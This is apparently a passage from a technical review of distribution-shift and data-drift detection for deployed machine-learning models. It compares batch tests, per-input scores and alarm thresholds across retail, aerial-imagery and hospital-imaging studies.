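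Counts can also reveal that a program has stopped receiving images, which a two-sample test can't detect because it has no batch to examine. This happened to two of the Mayo programs, one because somebody had changed the description attached to a type of scan. The team noticed when the weekly number of runs fell to zero.

### A table of 137.5 million rows

Pullu and colleagues, who reproduced the image experiments mentioned earlier, also tested batch detectors on one of Trendyol's own tables, which feeds the retailer's live recommendations. The table has 137.5 million rows, but 148 of its 158 single-number columns contained only zeros, including those meant to record clicks and purchases in the basket.

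The data had no real outcome, so the researchers invented a label. At first, a row counted as positive if a collection of products had any visual similarity to its starting item, which was true of 22% of rows. After the first 60% of the data, the label began to depend on textual similarity instead, which was true of 45%. The change was sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring. It affected the relationship between inputs and labels and left the input columns unchanged, so it was not covariate shift or new-class shift. The detectors could find the change only because they received the invented label as one of their 11 columns.

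Each type of change had a strong and a weak version. The strong version flipped between 5.2% and 10.3% of all labels, and the weak one between 0.29% and 0.57%. These are averages over the whole table, including the part before the change. In a fully affected window, the strong version flipped about 26% of labels and the weak one about 1.4%.

The researchers cut the table into 50 windows of about 2.75 million rows and compared each with a fixed reference set. The best test was a fast approximation of MMD, whose cost grows in proportion to the number of rows. The second was the sliced Wasserstein distance:

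| Test | Strong: shifted windows caught | Strong: false alarms | Weak: shifted windows caught | Weak: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate MMD | 80.4% | 3.2% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 82.7% | about 10% | 10–17% | 8–10% |

Neither test was useful on the weak version. A much simpler method might have worked on the strong version, which by the paper's figures raised the share of positive labels from 22% to about 32%. Anyone plotting that percentage would probably notice the change. The weak version raised it by only 0.6 percentage points. In principle, millions of rows are enough to detect such a change, but more data alone might not have helped, because two ordinary windows that the researchers examined differed from the reference by up to 2% of each column's average, which is about 0.4 points for the label.

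Each result comes from a single run, and the uncertainty is large. Approximate MMD detected the sudden change in 20 of 21 windows, with a 95% interval from 77% to 99%. It detected shift in 15 of 21 windows for each of the two slow changes, where the early windows contain few flipped labels.

Three of the four strong scenarios have a false alarm rate of 3.4%, or one window in 29, and that window is almost certainly number 25. Its score was about 20 times the average before the change, although nobody had altered it. The collections in it were 19% larger than those in the reference set and less similar to their starting items. The test had detected a real difference in Trendyol's data, which the scoring counted as a false alarm. An engineer would have had to investigate to learn whether the difference mattered.

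A KS test on each column raised an alarm on every window, shifted or not. The alarms came from columns of identification numbers, one of which has about 5.9 million distinct values. Pullu and colleagues compared the first 20,000 rows of each window with the first 10,000 reference rows, and the identification numbers in these samples differed systematically. This produced a KS distance of about 0.20 with or without drift, while the Bonferroni-corrected test raises an alarm at only about 0.02. The altered labels produced a distance of about 0.06. Removing the identification columns or sampling the windows and the reference data in the same way might have fixed the problem, but they left both to future work.

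The experiment is a good test of scale and messy columns, but a poor test of patterns over time. Before injecting the change, the researchers sorted the rows by a scrambled version of each collection's identifier. This spread rows from the same hour across the whole table and removed any natural daily pattern.

### Aerial photographs from another source

Almansour and Tonguz used a natural shift instead of an injected one in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained three networks on RESISC45, a set of aerial photographs labelled by type of scene, and tested them on two collections from other sources, AID and UCMerced. They kept only classes that the collections had in common, so any loss of accuracy came from the pictures and not from new classes:

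| Network | RESISC45, classes shared with AID | AID | RESISC45, classes shared with UCMerced | UCMerced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5% | 88.2% | 98.2% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.7% | 91.0% | 98.4% | 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.9% | 93.3% | 98.8% | 91.5% |

They then ran batch tests from two software libraries on the networks' features, in windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. With ResNet-18 and UCMerced, detection generally improved as the windows grew. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions instead of taking the largest gap, did well even with 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance rarely detected the shift in small windows.

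Per-input scores did much worse on the same shift. The highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.724, and the best score, the Mahalanobis distance, reached 0.773. FPR95 was between 0.83 and 0.88. The researchers used `pytorch-ood`, which treats OOD inputs as the positive class, so a threshold that catches 95% of the UCMerced images would probably also flag more than 80% of the familiar ones. But ResNet-18 labelled 84% of the UCMerced images correctly, so flagging those images would have prevented no mistakes.

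The comparison favours the batch tests because their shifted windows contained no clean images. To flag a shift in a window of 64 images, a KS test needs a gap of at least 0.17 between the window's distribution and the reference distribution, even with an unlimited reference set. If only 10% of the window had shifted, the expected gap could not exceed 0.1. A test on windows this small can therefore detect that a drone has flown into a new region, but not that an occasional image is strange. The study also scored the tests by the share of shifted windows they flagged, and Trendyol's per-column test would have scored 100% on that measure.

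### Patient groups in hospital images

Two medical studies changed the mix of patients under controlled conditions. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. They compared 4,000 ordinary X-rays with another 4,000, of which 5% to 50% came from a single patient group or hospital site and the rest were an ordinary sample. They applied MMD to a classifier's outputs, an autoencoder's features, and both together.

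The combined test detected 5% of extra patients aged 18 to 35 but needed 30% for patients over 65. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a group already makes up a fraction π of the patients, replacing a fraction δ of the sample with members of that group raises its share by only

δ(1 − π).

Patients over 65 were 62% of the total, so adding 30% raised their share by about 11 points, to 73%. Patients aged 18 to 35 were 6%, so adding 5% raised theirs by less than 5 points. The test still detected the smaller change, so the size of the change can't be the only factor. Perhaps young chests also differ more from the rest in how the networks represent them. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. Rarity alone doesn't explain it, because they found extra inpatients (57% of the total) easier to detect than extra outpatients (19%).

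The number of images also mattered. With 4,000 images on each side, the combined test detected extra male patients once they made up 40% of the sample. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1. A large radiology department might collect 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one could need months.

The same study includes a natural shift, the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020. The researchers compared samples of 500 images from 30-day periods separated by 30-day gaps. The combined test detected both the start and the end of the first wave, with some delay, while the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed. This is good evidence that a batch test can detect a real shift in chronological data, though this shift apparently did little harm to the classifier's performance.

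*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) used 130,486 photographs of the retina. The classifier detected eye damage caused by diabetes, and the share of serious cases it found ranged from 50% to 79% between ethnic groups. A clinic that mainly serves one group could therefore get much worse results than average. Only the composition of the whole batch would have changed. A detector that checks one photograph at a time would have nothing to flag, because the training data include that group and no single photograph would look unusual.

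Their best detector was a domain classifier trained on 1,000 images from each side. This table gives its detection rate by the number of further images in the test:

| Shifted batch contains only | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 0.36 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One ethnic group | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Images of merely adequate quality | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
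| Women | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

For the last row, the domain classifier reached a detection rate of 0.79 only after training on 30,000 images. The difficulty is understandable, because doctors cannot see a patient's sex in a retinal photograph. The classifier was one of the weaker methods in *Failing Loudly*, where it trained on half of each small batch. Koch and colleagues gave it far more images, which a new clinic would first have to collect.

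They also varied the strength of the quality shift by making low-quality images 5, 10 or 100 times as likely to appear in the sample. As expected, detection improved as the factor increased. Images of adequate quality made up 40% of the original data, so if those are the images they made more likely, even a factor of 5 raises their share to about 77%. We can learn little from the study about a clinic where the share rises slowly from 40% to 45%.

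### The case for routine monitoring

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. They argue that clinicians' checks are sporadic and rely on averages, so harm may already have occurred by the time anyone notices a decline. They propose a fixed sequence of statistical tests, first for a change in the data and then for a fall in performance beyond a set tolerance, with a further analysis to look for the patients affected.

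Monitoring inputs is useful even where a hospital regularly labels some cases because, as Kore and colleagues point out, the labelled sample can go out of date. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 7% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once its mix of patients. The measured error rate is 8.3%. If the mix reverses, the true rate rises to 18.7%, but the monthly check still gives 8.3%. A test on the inputs could alert the hospital to change its sample.

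Dolin and colleagues prefer hypothesis tests mainly because the tests have explicit error rates. Those rates depend on the data within each window being independent, which the paper assumes. The paper also criticises conformal prediction, a rival approach, because correlations between sites, treatments and points in time break that method's assumptions. The same correlations would undermine the tests the paper recommends, as the repeated camera frames did. The case for regular monitoring is strong, but a hospital would need to measure the false-alarm rate on its own past data before relying on the stated rate.

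Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested such a system on past chest X-rays from two British hospital trusts. For each finding, such as an abnormality, the system accumulates evidence that a program has started to report it too often or too rarely. The researchers used simulations to set the alarm limits so that each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Ten findings with two directions each make 20 charts, so one false alarm would still be expected on average. The researchers, some of whom work for the company behind the platform, found that the outputs were mostly stable. They could report this result for only one trust, because the system had deleted the other's raw data after 30 days. The study supports the claim that hospitals can run such a monitor, but the data contained no shift of known size, so the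 study can't show how much the monitor would catch.

### Alarms that never stop

Trendyol's per-column test caught every window labelled as shifted, but it also raised an alarm on every other window, so an engineer could not have used it to tell when the data had shifted.

One cause is a reference set that doesn't match the situation. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) considers a classifier for animal photographs whose reference set includes pictures from day and night. A recent batch taken at night differs from that set, so a two-sample test should reject. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) explains that the test then raises an alarm at every step, which makes it impossible to notice an unexpected change. Comparing night pictures only with other night pictures solves this simple case. For harder cases, *Context-Aware Drift Detection* lets the engineer name the conditions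 that may vary and raises an alarm only for differences that those conditions don't explain.

Another cause is a threshold that ignores the size of the batch. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested five common detectors on data without drift, and one of them, the population stability index (PSI), raised alarms almost constantly with fewer than about 200 samples. PSI sorts values into bins and computes

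PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) log(q_i/p_i),

where p_i and q_i are the shares of reference and new values in bin i. Random variation alone makes this positive. With ten bins and n values on each side, its average is about 18/n when nothing has changed. If the alarm threshold is 0.1, the false-alarm rate is about 83% for n = 100, 35% for n = 200 and practically zero for n = 1,000. The KS test adjusts its threshold to the sample size, but the paper found that it too raised a noticeable number of false alarms under standard settings.

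Repeated testing also adds false alarms. A daily test at the 0.05 level produces about 18 a year. *What Changed?* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for data streams, warns that repeating an ordinary test on every new block is invalid and turns borderline cases into confident but nearly random alarms.

Other alarms are correct but irrelevant because the change they detect does no harm. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal features of chest X-ray classifiers without changing their outputs, and a monitor on the features raised an alarm all six times.

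Koch and colleagues describe the work each alarm would require for a medical product under European rules. The manufacturer would have to look for the cause, reconsider whether the product's benefits still outweigh its risks, and document the result even if no action was needed. Investigating eighteen false alarms a year would be expensive, and staff might well stop taking alarms seriously.

A stricter threshold reduces the number of false alarms but delays the real ones. *KAISEN* (2026) measured this trade-off for models that predict patients' risks, using windows of 1,200 patients and 48 artificial shifts. Raising the threshold from four to eight standard deviations increased the average time between false alarms from 10 windows to 52. The number of shifts detected fell only from 41 to 38, but the average delay rose from about 1,800 patients to 3,400. These averages understate the delay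 because they leave out shifts that the monitor never detected.

The right threshold also depends on the patients. With the threshold at six standard deviations, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three test cohorts, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could therefore get constant false alarms, or no alarms when its data shifts.
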